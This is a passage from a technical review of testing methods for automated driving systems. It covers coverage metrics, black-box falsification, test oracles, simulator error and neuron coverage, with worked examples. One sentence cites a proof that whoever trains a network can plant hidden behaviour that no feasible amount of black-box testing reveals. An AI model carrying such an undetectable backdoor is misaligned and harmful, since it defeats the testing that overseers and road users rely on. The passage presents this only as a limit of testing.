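A test set that covers every pair therefore misses more than half of the triples. Engineers can require all triples instead, which takes at least 64 tests, but the set can then miss combinations of four factors. How much this matters depends on how many factors real failures involve. Nobody seems to have a good figure for driving networks, and because these networks combine thousands of pixels, there is little reason to expect that covering two factors will usually be enough.

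Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, adapted the idea to neural networks. Their metric, k-projection coverage, is t-way coverage with weights. Experts give each value a weight for its importance, and the number of examples that a combination needs is the product of its weights. If "night" and "rain" each have a weight of 3, the data must contain nine rainy night scenes. For pairs, the score is

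coverage = Σ min(N(p), w(p)) / Σ w(p),

where the sums run over all pairs p, N(p) is the number of examples that contain the pair, and w(p) is the number required. Extra examples of a common pair don't raise the score. Engineers can also write rules that exclude impossible combinations, such as sunshine at night.

The paper's example has 20 factors with three values each. They form 3,486,784,401 complete combinations but only 1,710 pairs and 30,780 triples (the paper prints 10,260 triples, apparently from multiplying by 9 instead of 27). Cheng and colleagues also proved that finding the smallest test set that covers all triples is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. In practice, engineers settle for a reasonably small set.

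Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018) include the metric in nn-dependability-kit, an open-source toolbox, and demonstrate it on six photographs of a German motorway, sorted by weather, time of day, lane, road curvature and road surface. The categories allow 72 combinations, of which the photographs cover 8.3%. They also allow 57 pairs of values from different categories, of which the photographs cover 32, or 56%. The tool then recommends what to record next, in this case a cloudy night on a dry right-hand bend in the inner lane, which would add seven new pairs. This is a sensible way to direct a recording team, which might otherwise drive thousands of kilometres through similar traffic.

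Covering all 57 pairs is a very weak standard for deciding that testing is finished. With equal weights of 1, nine well-chosen photographs would be enough to reach 100% coverage, which is too little evidence to justify putting a detector in a car.

### Is there a minimum?

A threshold such as 95% would mean little on its own, since the six motorway photographs cover 8.3% of full combinations but 56% of pairs. An engineer can also raise the coverage figure by dropping a factor that is hard to find on the road.

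De Gelder and his colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO set out these choices openly. They sort scenarios into categories such as "cut-in" and attach tags to them. With N(L, C) as the number of recorded scenarios in category C that have tag L, their tag-based score is

coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories).

The assessor has to choose the categories, the tags and the number of examples required for each combination (n). De Gelder and colleagues applied the metric to HighD, which contains drone recordings of more than 40,000 km of driving on German motorways. They found over 200,000 scenarios using ten categories and 18 tags. The score was 100% at n = 10. It was still 100% for some groups of tags at n = 100, and it fell as n increased further. The 18 tags describe the type, position and movement of other vehicles. None of them concerns weather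 or light, so the data could have scored 100% even if they included no driving on wet roads.

The ISO standards name the things to count but do not remove this freedom. De Gelder and colleagues leave the assessor to choose n with the help of other statistical measures.

In their work for PRISSMA, Régnier and colleagues call coverage the biggest problem of the scenario approach, in a section headed "How to ensure minimum coverage?". The ideal would be a set of scenarios that is both necessary and sufficient, but they consider this an open research problem. They offer a guide to good practice and do not set a numerical minimum.

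More practically, Régnier and colleagues advise matching the effort to the type of scenario. Where nothing threatens the vehicle, a design audit and a light sample of tests are enough. Degraded conditions need more detailed sampling, to check that the vehicle switches to its fallback behaviour at the right moment. Critical scenarios in which the vehicle should avoid an accident, but might not, need systematic testing. If the accident is unavoidable and the vehicle can only reduce the harm, experts should select the tests. They see no proven use in testing accidents that the vehicle can neither avoid nor make less severe. They also warn that ordinary and critical scenarios are not clearly separated and that the distinction depends on the vehicle's design, which makes any percentage "of critical scenarios" hard to compare between manufacturers.

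*Evidence to Be Provided on the Development Process*, a companion report from the same project by Marliere, Habib and colleagues, makes the system's provider accountable for coverage. The provider should choose suitable coverage criteria, work down from functional scenarios to parameter ranges and individual tests, and document the coverage rate achieved at each level. Auditors then check the process and its results. The pass mark of 80 in the report's audit table applies to the score for the whole audit, not to the share of scenarios tested.

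The parts of European law that Régnier and colleagues summarise take a similar approach. Regulation 2022/1426, which governs type approval for fully automated vehicles, bases the assessment partly on the scenarios most relevant to the ODD, but somebody still has to judge which scenarios those are. Some rule may contain a coverage figure, but the questions engineers still ask make clear that no such figure has become an accepted standard.

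### What one carmaker's engineers wanted to know

Song, Nouri and colleagues (*From Research to Practice*, 2026) asked practitioners at an established car company what they found hardest about testing an ADS, then searched the research literature for answers. They do not name the company, though two of the four authors work at Volvo Cars. Four practitioners proposed 12 questions. Five practitioners, only one of whom had helped write the questions, then rated each question for importance and urgency on a five-point scale.

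Half of the questions concerned completeness. The question of which coverage metrics define "enough testing" when several road users react to one another scored 2.80, the joint lowest rating. Two questions about end-to-end driving shared the highest rating, 4.40: how the architecture changes the testing strategy, and how to argue that testing of such a system is complete. With five raters, a one-point change by one person moves an average by 0.2, so the exact order means little. The gap between 2.80 and 4.40 is probably real, and suggests these engineers were more worried about how to argue that testing of the new architecture is complete than about finding another metric.

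For the two top questions, Song and colleagues screened 1,389 search results and kept 17 papers. Sixteen of these proposed ways to generate dangerous scenarios, and only one dealt with completeness. Its method starts from driving skills such as changing lanes, retrieves matching scenarios from real recordings, learns how their parameters vary together, and generates plausible variations.

The researchers showed 21 practitioners all 17. The practitioners found the method for completeness highly relevant because it resembled what they were already doing, but it didn't tell them when to stop. They still lacked a way to set a coverage target, know what level was achievable, measure coverage meaningfully, and relate the result to safety. They also repeatedly objected that even simple scenarios have too many parameters, which leads to the same combinatorial explosion as in the braking grid.

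This evidence comes from one company and a rapid review, which does not try to find every relevant paper. The review covered only end-to-end systems, and more has been published on coverage in general. Still, the company's staff have long experience of testing vehicles and would be unlikely to have asked what coverage to aim for if a standard had given them a usable answer.

### Weighting situations by how often they occur

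Coverage metrics normally count a situation that occurs every minute the same as one that occurs every ten years. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that this makes combinatorial test results misleading for learned components, because nobody can fix each error individually and what matters is how often errors occur.

He illustrates this with a network that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Both testers covered both animals, but neither used the proportions found in Germany, where there are about four cats for every three dogs and the accuracy in use would be 90.7%. A test set that covers all pairs of driving conditions can mislead in the same way, since it may include snow as often as sunshine.

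Wiesbrock proposes assigning a probability to every class of situation in the ODD. Listing the probability of each combination by hand would be impractical, so the modeller specifies how often each value occurs on its own and describes the dependencies between values with simple functions, for example that low temperatures are more likely in winter. An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of the combinations, and engineers draw test cases at random from the model.

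Random sampling gives them a stopping rule. If p is the expected failure rate and d the acceptable error in measuring it, the number of tests for 95% confidence is about

n = (1.96/d)² × p.

To measure a failure rate to within half its value, engineers need about 15,400 test scenarios if the rate is one in 1,000 and 15.4 million if it is one in a million. The same arithmetic applies to the test miles in the previous section, and it is equally discouraging for very rare failures.

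Engineers can still use older tests by assigning each one to its class and reweighting the results, as in accelerated testing. Reweighting cannot help with a class that has no tests.

A representative sample can also contain far too few rare, dangerous scenarios to judge how the vehicle handles them. If black ice occurs in one scenario in 5,000, a random sample of 15,400 contains only about three icy ones. An average may also hide a higher risk to one group of people. Wiesbrock gives the example of a detector that must miss no more than one person in 100 million. It could meet this target on average while missing people with dark skin twice as often as the target allows. He proposes setting the requirement separately for each group and sampling within it. The same could be done for ice, but someone must first decide which groups need their own target, which again raises the question of what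 belongs on the list.

The proposal is new, and its detailed example concerns automatic trains. A train follows a known track, and much of the relevant space lies close to the rails, whereas someone modelling city traffic would need credible estimates of how often far more kinds of behaviour occur. Wiesbrock reports that even rough models gave better results than combinatorial selection in his earlier experiments. However, a poor estimate of how often pedestrians step out between parked cars would lead directly to a poor estimate of the failure rate.

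### Situations nobody listed

All these percentages are calculated against a list, so anything missing from the list cannot lower the score. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, finds the same limit in methods that group recorded traffic into typical scenarios. The groups cover the space of scenarios only if engineers chose a complete set of features to describe it.

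Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, show how much a missing factor can matter. They trained a network to mark railway tracks in images and measured the pair coverage of its test data with nn-dependability-kit. The data covered 712 of 714 pairs (99.7%), but the weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, with none for fog. Adding artificial fog to the test images lowered the network's score for matching the correct areas of the image from 57.7% to 43.9%. In a second experiment, on recognising stop signs, the missing condition was snow, and adding it artificially raised the share of missed signs from 3.3% to 32.6%.

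Artificial weather may be harder or easier for a network than real weather, so the size of these drops is uncertain. But they occurred despite a coverage score of 99.7%. Sahu and Carlan add that a single image can be enough to count a combination as covered, even if the network would fail on the next hundred images of that combination.

One way developers can look for situations they left out is to check whether their categories account for everything in the recordings. De Gelder and colleagues found that their ten categories covered only about 75% of the moments in the motorway data. In the rest, the car had no other vehicle near it, or none doing anything that the categories described. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead raised the figure to 100%. This gap was harmless, but the check can only find situations that somebody has recorded. De Gelder and colleagues leave the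 completeness of the recordings to future research.

Statistical methods can also help estimate how many types of scenario the tests have missed, and De Gelder and colleagues cite work by Hauer and others on this problem. The Good–Turing estimate, a classic tool for such problems, uses the number of types that have appeared exactly once. If there are many of these, there are probably more types that haven't appeared yet. The chance that the next encounter belongs to an unseen type is roughly the number of types seen once divided by the total number of encounters. Suppose engineers sort 50,000 recorded encounters and find 20 types that occur only once. They should expect an unseen type about once in every 2,500 encounters, so a fleet with 100,000 encounters a day would have about 40 such encounters daily.

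The estimate doesn't measure how dangerous those 40 would be. It also depends on recognising new types as new. Software that labels fog as "cloudy", for example, will never report fog as a new type. As with test miles, the recordings must resemble the driving in question, so a count made in July is very weak evidence about driving in January.

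## What can black-box testing not show?

Engineers can have a computer search for dangerous situations instead of listing them in advance. The computer runs the vehicle's software in a simulator thousands of times, changing the traffic until something goes wrong. This is a form of black-box testing, which uses only a system's inputs and outputs, so it works as well on a network with millions of weights as on a three-line formula. Black-box tests are good at finding failures, but it is much harder to justify conclusions from the tests a vehicle passes.

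### How a search finds a crash

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual setup for black-box testing. A program called the adversary controls the "disturbances", such as a pedestrian's movements, another car's braking or noise in a sensor. Each simulated run has a sequence of disturbances x, with one entry per time step, and a model of traffic gives its probability p(x). Falsification is the search for any x that makes the vehicle break a stated safety rule. Engineers can also search for the most probable x that does so, or estimate the total probability of failure.

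Trying sequences at random wastes nearly every run when failures are rare. The adversary therefore uses a cost function, c(x), that measures how close a run came to failure. A common choice is the miss distance, the smallest gap between the vehicle and anything it might hit. Runs with miss distances of 9 m and 0.5 m both pass, but the search will concentrate on variations of the second. One method, simulated annealing, makes small random changes to x and keeps those that lower c(x). It also sometimes keeps a change that raises c(x), because otherwise it could get stuck at a near miss that no small change brings closer to failure.

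The crashes that are easiest to find may be absurd, such as a pedestrian sprinting sideways into a car that has already stopped. Adaptive stress testing steers the search towards plausible ones. At every time step, the adversary chooses a disturbance and receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the disturbance's probability, so less probable disturbances bring larger penalties. It also receives a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. Logarithms of probabilities add up to the logarithm of their product, so the failing run with the smallest total penalty is also the most probable one. Ten disturbances with a probability of one half each bring a total penalty of 6.9, while a single one-in-a-million disturbance brings 13.8.

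A Stanford AI Lab blog post describes researchers using this method on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They could not see the simulator's state and controlled events only through the seed of its random-number generator, but they still found failures. A company could let an outside tester search its system this way without revealing how it works. Another search found that an adaptive cruise control could fail when the car ahead moved in complicated ways that random sampling would rarely have produced.

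Estimating the probability of failure takes more than one crash. Multilevel splitting, one of the algorithms in the survey, divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose engineers want to know how often an ADS hits a pedestrian who steps into the road:

1. Draw 1,000 disturbance sequences from p, simulate each one and record the miss distance.
2. Sort the runs and keep the closest 100. If the hundredth has a miss distance of 12 m, about a tenth of all encounters come closer than 12 m.
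3. Copy these 100 until there are 1,000 again. Change each copy in ten small random steps, rejecting any step that takes the miss distance back above 12 m and otherwise favouring the sequences that p makes more likely.
4. Sort the new runs, keep the closest 100, and repeat with the smaller miss distance as the limit.
5. Stop when the limit reaches zero, which is a collision, and multiply the fractions.

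If five rounds bring the limit down to 0.3 m and 200 of the next 1,000 runs end in a collision, the estimate is 0.1⁵ × 0.2, or one collision in 500,000 encounters. This takes about 51,000 simulations, whereas ordinary sampling would need 10 million to produce 20 collisions.

### When the search finds nothing

Stanford AI Lab lists as an open question how confident we can be that a system is safe when tests find no failures. If the tests are drawn at random from realistic traffic, the formula for failure-free miles applies, and 3,000 tests without a failure give 95% confidence that fewer than one encounter in 1,000 ends in failure. The formula doesn't apply to the results of a directed search, because its tests aren't drawn at random.

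The search also depends on near misses to guide it towards a crash. Suppose a network fails to detect a lorry only when the sun is within one degree of the lorry's upper edge. With the sun two degrees away, the car stops normally with 9 m to spare, so the miss distance does not guide the search towards the failure. Multilevel splitting could then give a very low and apparently precise crash probability without ever having sampled the failure.

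An older line of research examines when a set of tests is enough to identify a program. *Beyond Pass/Fail* (Rahman and Eisty, 2025) traces it to Elaine Weyuker, who in the early 1980s described testing as an attempt to infer a program from its outputs. On this view, the tests are adequate if the inferred program is equivalent to the one under test. If engineers know that a controller brakes below some fixed distance, a few tests can locate that distance closely. For a large network, however, countless other networks would give the same outputs on every test but different outputs on untested inputs. Later work aimed only to show that a program is probably and approximately correct, which takes a finite number of random tests but allows rare errors.

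Black-box testing can also miss a failure that someone has hidden on purpose. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a network can plant behaviour in it that no feasible number of queries would reveal.

### How far one pass extends

A test can say something about its neighbours if the vehicle's behaviour changes gradually. Let m be the safety margin in a test, for instance the gap left after the car has stopped. Suppose engineers know that the margin never changes by more than L for each unit of change in the input. At a distance r from the tested input, the margin is then at least

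m − L × r,

which is above zero as long as r is smaller than m/L. One pass therefore covers every input within a radius of m/L.

By the braking formula from the earlier example, a car travelling at 24 m/s needs 40.8 m to stop. If an obstacle comes into view 50 m ahead, that leaves a margin of 9.2 m. Up to 30 m/s, each extra metre per second adds at most 3.95 m to the stopping distance. A test at 24 m/s therefore also covers speeds up to 9.2/3.95 = 2.3 m/s higher, and the formula gives a stopping distance under 50 m at 26.3 m/s.

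This works because the formula is known. If a network replaces it, the decision to brake may change abruptly between two neighbouring speeds, and the margin then drops from several metres to a collision. Tests can't rule this out. Engineers can get a lower limit on L by comparing pairs of results, but a steeper change may always lie between two tested points. An upper limit has to come from knowledge of the controller itself. Some abrupt changes are also correct, since a good driver joining a main road goes if the gap is just large enough and waits if it is slightly smaller.

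Even with a known L, the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as it did for the braking grid. If every input is scaled to run from 0 to 1, distance is measured by the largest change in any one input, and m/L is 0.05, then each test covers a cube with sides of 0.1. Covering k inputs therefore takes at least 10ᵏ tests, or 10 billion for ten inputs. Halving the margin doubles the number of tests needed along each input, which multiplies this minimum by 2ᵏ, so narrow margins, where testing matters most, need by far the most tests.

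Scenarios that unfold over time have many more than ten inputs. A pedestrian who can accelerate in two directions at each of 50 time steps adds 100 inputs. In their survey, Corso and colleagues describe a coverage measure called "dispersion", the radius of the largest region without a test. Engineers would have a proof if they could get dispersion below m/L everywhere, but Corso and colleagues note that it is hard to compute in many dimensions.

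### Lucky passes and unfair failures

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) argues that many published test methods don't measure what they are supposed to. A false rejection happens when a vehicle fails a test that no vehicle with the same brakes and engine could have passed. A false acceptance happens when a vehicle passes a test for reasons unrelated to how it drove.

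Searches for crashes are especially prone to false rejections, because the easiest way to cause a crash is to make another car drive recklessly. Li and colleagues report, from earlier work, that simulated traffic was at fault in 151 of the 192 crashes produced by a tool called AV-Fuzzer, and in all 1,109 produced by a method that placed other vehicles at random and kept their speeds constant. Crash counts can also include the same failure many times. Another tool, DoppelTest, reported 52 crashes, of which only four were distinct.

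A merge illustrates false acceptance. A car approaches a main road from a side road while another vehicle approaches on the main road, which has priority. They start at distances x₁ and x₂ from the merge point and have speeds v₁ and v₂. Suppose the first car ignores the traffic and holds its speed. The two can collide only if both are within d metres of the merge point at the same time, which requires

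|x₁/v₁ − x₂/v₂| ≤ d/v₁ + d/v₂.

At equal speeds this becomes |x₁ − x₂| ≤ 2d. With d = 5 m, the careless car passes whenever the starting distances differ by more than 10 m. If a tester picks both distances at random between 0 and 100 m, the car would pass 81% of the tests even though it cannot see at all.

Li and colleagues therefore want to count a test only if the vehicle would fail it by keeping its speed. They make a similar objection to the crash rates per mile that companies publish, because long stretches of driving may contain no conflict with other road users. The objection is strong for a short record but weaker for hundreds of millions of city miles, which must have included a great many conflicts, although the total mileage doesn't show how many or how difficult they were.

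### Two assumptions about autopilots

To reduce the number of tests, engineers usually assume that if a system handles a hard case, it will also handle easier ones. Li and colleagues call an autopilot with this property rational. They define case A as harder than case B if every safe way of handling A would also be safe in B. In the hardest cases of the merge, the approaching vehicle is travelling at the speed limit and a stationary car is just beyond the merge point.

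The vehicle's acceleration and braking determine the hardest case that still allows a safe merge. If the car takes 4 s to reach the merge point and arrives at 10 m/s, and the limit on the main road is 15 m/s, the approaching vehicle must start at least 60 m away. By the braking formula, the stationary car must be at least 8.25 m past the merge point. A rational autopilot that merges safely with 60 m and 8.25 m will also do so with 80 m and 20 m, so a few tests near the limit would show whether it merges safely in all the easier cases.

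The second assumption, determinacy, is that a vehicle that completes a manoeuvre safely should also succeed when a test starts from any point along the way. For example, a car braking at a constant 8 m/s² takes 56.25 m to stop from 30 m/s and slows to 27.5 m/s after about 9 m. A car that starts braking at 27.5 m/s needs the same 47.3 m that remain, so the test from 30 m/s also covers the one from 27.5 m/s. If both assumptions hold, and stopping distance and acceleration change steadily with speed, a small set of tests from the longest distance and a few starting speeds could represent the whole range.

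Li and colleagues checked these assumptions in simulation on eight openly available autopilots, four with a modular pipeline and four trained end to end. Unlabelled percentages below are "transition safety failures", in which the autopilot went ahead although the gap was too short. Percentages marked "irrational" are unsafe results in an easier case after the autopilot passed a harder one. "Stuck" means the autopilot never went ahead, however large the gap.

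| Autopilot | Merge | Lane change | Intersection, yield signs | Intersection, traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo (modular) | 0.8% | 29.4%; irrational 3.9% | 55.4% | 27.9% |
| Autoware (modular) | 18.0% | stuck from every start | 61.2% | 16.7% |
| Carla (modular) | 9.0% | 17.5%; stuck from 2 of 4 starts | 47.5% | stuck from 2 of 4 starts |
| LGSVL (modular) | 31.5% | 10.5% | 58.1% | unsafe from every start |
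| InterFuser (end-to-end) | 5.1%; irrational 1.7% | 12.5%; irrational 3.8% | 65.5% | 6.7% |
| MILE (end-to-end) | 9.5% | stuck from every start | 60.3% | 16.0%; irrational 7.3% |
| Transfuser (end-to-end) | 6.8%; irrational 4.2% | stuck from every start | 71.5% | stuck from every start |
| LMDrive (end-to-end) | 2.5%; irrational 4.9% | stuck from every start | unsafe from every start | unsafe from every start |

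Apollo also waited needlessly in 12.7% of the merge tests. The table's entries for LMDrive deserve less weight because they disagree with the paper's text, which attributes some of LMDrive's failures at intersections to taking the wrong route.

Five of the eight autopilots were irrational in at least one type of scenario. Irrational failures appear in five of the sixteen end-to-end results but only one of the modular results, which suggests a real difference, though four autopilots of each kind are a small sample. Some of the inconsistencies would surprise a human driver. LMDrive merged ahead of a vehicle 35 m from the merge point, but waited for both vehicles when the researchers added a second one 10 m behind the first. In earlier experiments by the same group, autopilots passed a test and then failed it after the researchers rotated the whole arrangement of vehicles on the map.

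None of the eight was determinate when accelerating, and only LGSVL was when braking. The Carla autopilot crossed an intersection safely after starting at 5.0 m/s. After 2.7 m, it was moving at 6.3 m/s and the other vehicle was 20.75 m away. When the researchers started a new test from exactly that situation, the autopilot accelerated less and the two vehicles collided. In the braking tests, Apollo needed 26.0 m more to stop from 27.5 m/s when it started at that speed than when it had slowed to it from 30 m/s. For Autoware, the difference was 22.1 m.

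Part of this braking result may be due to reaction delay, which would make it less alarming. A car that is already slowing has its brakes on, while one that starts a new test must first react. The 26.0 m difference is just under one second of travel at 27.5 m/s, so a reaction delay of that length would explain all of it. Even the braking formula would be indeterminate by 5.5 m because of its 0.2 s delay. Engineers could address this by including the state of the brakes in the starting situation. That is harder for a network that remembers many earlier camera frames, because the starting situation must also include its memory.

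Li and colleagues conclude that strong safety guarantees are currently impossible and will remain so unless developers design autopilots to be rational and determinate, which they find hard to imagine for an end-to-end system. Their experiments support a somewhat narrower claim. The failure percentages are not crash rates, because the researchers deliberately tested near the limit of what was possible, from two or four starting positions per scenario. They also tested no commercial robotaxis. Their main point is that anyone who draws conclusions about easy cases from hard ones must show that this is valid for the particular vehicle, and that point doesn't depend on the percentages.

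### The case for black-box testing

These objections concern what engineers can infer from a passed test. A crash found by falsification is informative even if the controller is neither rational nor determinate, provided a competent driver could have avoided the crash. Engineers can also estimate the failure rate without assuming either property, because a random sample of encounters measures how often a controller fails whether it is erratic or consistent. Li and colleagues found every irrational result in their table by black-box testing.

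Searches also lead to repairs. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) ran 20,635 tests of the planning software in Baidu's Apollo and found 520 hazardous behaviours, which they traced by hand to 15 causes. They patched four of these causes, and the resulting problems disappeared without apparent side effects. Their method uses the planner's code to choose scenarios, so it isn't purely black-box, and they report that it found more faults than the methods they compared it with. This suggests using knowledge of a system's internals wherever it is available. Large end-to-end networks provide much less of this knowledge, and Corso and colleagues say that black-box validation is often the only feasible option for large, complex systems.

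Waiting to find failures in road tests is worse. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) points out that these tests usually come at the end of the design process and carry the same risks to life that engineers are trying to avoid.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

Every test needs an oracle, which is a way to decide whether the vehicle passed, and good driving is hard to define. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. Detecting a collision is easy, and engineers can write some rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about events over time. Corso and colleagues give an example from aviation, where two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same time. A program can check such a rule and calculate how close a flight came to breaking it, which gives the search its cost function.

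Most traffic rules are harder to check. To judge who has priority at a junction, the oracle must know what the lanes and signs mean and what every vehicle is doing. Li and colleagues report that common simulators often don't provide this information. Many tools therefore check only simple rules, such as stopping at red lights. Others use substitutes such as time-to-collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. A car 20 m behind another and closing at 5 m/s has a time-to-collision of 4 s, but whether that is a failure depends on whether its driver is about to brake.

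A driving situation may also have several acceptable responses. Kim and colleagues describe a stationary vehicle blocking the lane, where an ADS might reasonably wait, change lanes, or pull out briefly and return. An oracle that compares the vehicle's path with a single ideal path would reject two of these. An oracle that checks only for collisions would accept an ADS that waits behind a parked car forever, and it would have passed the autopilots that never changed lanes in Li and colleagues' tests. SafePlanner therefore checks for collisions, immobility and failure to complete the route.

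Metamorphic testing avoids some of these problems by comparing two runs. Engineers may not know the ideal path through a junction, but they know that rotating the whole map shouldn't change it. If the vehicle passes one version and fails the other, something is wrong. The method misses consistent mistakes, since a network that always ignores cyclists will ignore them in every rotation. Researchers have also tried using large language models to decide who was at fault in a simulated crash, but Li and colleagues note that the models' verdicts can differ from people's.

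### From the simulator to the road

Simulators contain errors, so a pass or a failure in simulation may not match what would happen on the road. Suppose the simulated brakes slow a car at 8 m/s², but the real brakes, on worn tyres, slow it at only 7 m/s². The car is travelling at 24 m/s when an obstacle comes into view 45 m away, and braking starts 0.2 s later. In the simulator the car stops with 4.2 m to spare. On the road it needs 45.9 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 3.6 m/s.

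If such errors may make the simulated margin wrong by up to e metres, then under the margin argument one simulated pass covers a radius of only (m − e)/L. Here the simulator's margin is 5.1 m too large and m is 4.2 m, so the pass doesn't cover the scenario that the engineers tested. They can estimate e by repeating some scenarios on a closed track, but this gives the error only for those scenarios and the condition of the car they used. Errors in how a simulator draws rain or low sun are harder to express in metres, because they change the network's input.

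Searching for failures can make flaws in the simulator a bigger problem. The search looks for the lowest value of its objective function anywhere in the simulated world. If the simulator lets a pedestrian accelerate impossibly fast or draws a lorry incorrectly from one angle, the search is likely to find crashes that depend on that flaw. Engineers then spend time on crashes that couldn't happen. They can at least see and dismiss those, but a real failure that the simulator cannot reproduce never appears in the results.

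Simulators also leave out parts of the world. Li and colleagues report that the ten built-in maps of CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, contain only two roundabouts, so randomly chosen routes will seldom include one. Kim and colleagues could not test every change of situation that Apollo's planner allows, because simulator maps may lack the annotations the planner needs. Their 20,635 tests exercised 83.6% of the planner's functions but only 63.2% of its decision outcomes. Missing map data may explain part of the shortfall, and on a real street the planner could still make decisions that the tests never triggered.

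## Does measuring activity inside the network show that it was tested enough?

Black-box test results do not show how much of the system the tests exercised. Engineers can measure this in ordinary software by recording which parts of the code ran. Since 2017, researchers have tried to do the same for neural networks by recording which neurons respond. A neuron is a small computing unit that adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a single number.

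### Coverage in ordinary code

A conventional braking function might have three yes-or-no inputs: whether the radar reports an obstacle within braking distance, whether the camera does, and whether the car is moving. The function should brake if (radar or camera) and moving.

Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that the tests have run. One test in which all three inputs are "yes" runs the brake command and reaches 100%. Branch coverage also counts the case where the function doesn't brake, so it needs another test, for example with all three inputs "no". If the programmer typed "and" instead of "or", the car would brake only when both sensors report the obstacle, but both tests would still pass, with 100% branch coverage.

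Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is stricter. For each condition, the tests must show that changing it alone can change the outcome. Four tests are enough here:

| Test | Radar | Camera | Moving | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | brake |
| 2 | no | no | yes | don't brake |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | brake |
| 4 | yes | no | no | don't brake |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the radar, tests 2 and 3 only in the camera, and tests 1 and 4 only in whether the car is moving. The mistyped function fails tests 1 and 3. A decision with ten independent conditions needs about 11 such tests, whereas testing every combination would take 1,024. ISO 26262 highly recommends modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) at ASIL D, its strictest safety level.

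Code coverage measures reveal little about how thoroughly a network was tested, because every input passes through the same arithmetic. Even relu(z) = max(0, z), the function that most modern neurons apply, runs the same code whether it leaves a positive sum unchanged or turns a negative one into zero. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that a single random input achieved 100% code coverage in most of the systems they tested but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

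### Counting neurons instead of statements

Pei and colleagues therefore proposed neuron coverage. For a set of tests T and a threshold t, it is

NC(T, t) = (neurons whose output exceeds t in at least one test) / (all neurons).

The tester chooses t, and this choice can greatly change the score. In a six-neuron example from Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, the same input scores 67% at t = 0 and 17% at t = 0.75.

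A neuron that is barely active may behave differently from one that is strongly active, so later measures divide the outputs more finely. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a survey of 89 papers, describe several of them. DeepGauge, published in 2018, first records the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data. It then divides this range into k equal sections and calculates

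k-multisection coverage = (sections reached by at least one test) / (k × number of neurons).

A companion measure, neuron boundary coverage, is based on outputs outside the range each neuron produced in training. It adds the number of neurons that some test pushes below their range to the number that some test pushes above it, then divides the sum by twice the number of neurons.

Sun, Huang and Kroening adapted MC/DC to neural networks in 2018 by treating the neurons in one layer as conditions and each neuron in the next layer as a decision. In their "sign-sign" version, a neuron a in one layer and a neuron b in the next count as a covered pair if, between two tests, a switches on or off, all the other neurons in a's layer stay as they were, and b switches too. Three other versions replace one or both of the switches with a large enough change in value. If two neighbouring layers have 1,000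 neurons each, there are a million such pairs between them. Switching from one ordinary photograph to another will rarely change just one neuron in a layer, so a computer usually has to construct the tests.

Other measures compare the whole pattern of activity with what is normal for the network. Surprise coverage calculates how far each test's activations lie from those of the training data, divides the range of distances into intervals, and reports the share of intervals that contain a test. A good test set should then include familiar inputs as well as strange ones. NeuraL Coverage (NLC), which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023, measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. For a layer of m neurons, it is

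NLC = (1/m²) Σ |cov(i, j)|,

where the sum runs over all pairs of neurons i and j, and cov is their covariance. The totals for all layers are then added up.

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that NLC needs no threshold but lacks some basic properties of a coverage measure. Suppose two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, a variance of 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the larger set has tested more. Yuan and colleagues avoid such drops by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. When Kim, Humbatova and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. They also found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every network they examined.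 NLC also has no maximum, so engineers can't use the score to determine when they have tested enough.

### Full coverage of a two-neuron network

A network small enough to work out by hand shows how little full neuron coverage can mean. It has one input, x, between 0 and 1, and its output is

y = relu(x) − 2·relu(x − 0.5).

Suppose y is a scaled brake command that must never fall below 0.2. At x = 0.6, the two neurons give 0.6 and 0.1, so both are active and y = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The test passes, and neuron coverage at t = 0 is 100%. At x = 0.9, the same two neurons are active and give 0.9 and 0.4, but y = 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, so the network fails. The network meets its requirement only for x between 0.2 and 0.8, so it fails on 40% of the input range.

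Raising the threshold to 0.25 doesn't solve the problem, because a test at x = 0.78 still activates both neurons and passes with 0.22. Testing every combination of active and inactive neurons doesn't solve it either. Only two combinations occur when x is above 0, and tests at 0.3 and 0.6 cover both and pass.

DeepGauge's finer ranges do better. With three sections per neuron, covering the top section of the second neuron requires an output above 0.33, which means an x above 0.83, where every test fails. This works because the example has only one input and each neuron's output rises with it, so dividing the outputs also divides the inputs, much like the grid for the braking controller. In a camera network, many different images can put a neuron in the same section, so a pass on one is weak evidence about the others.

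High neuron coverage may also be easy to reach in larger networks. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly 100% of the neurons, and reports finding more failures after coverage was complete.

### Does raising coverage find more faults?

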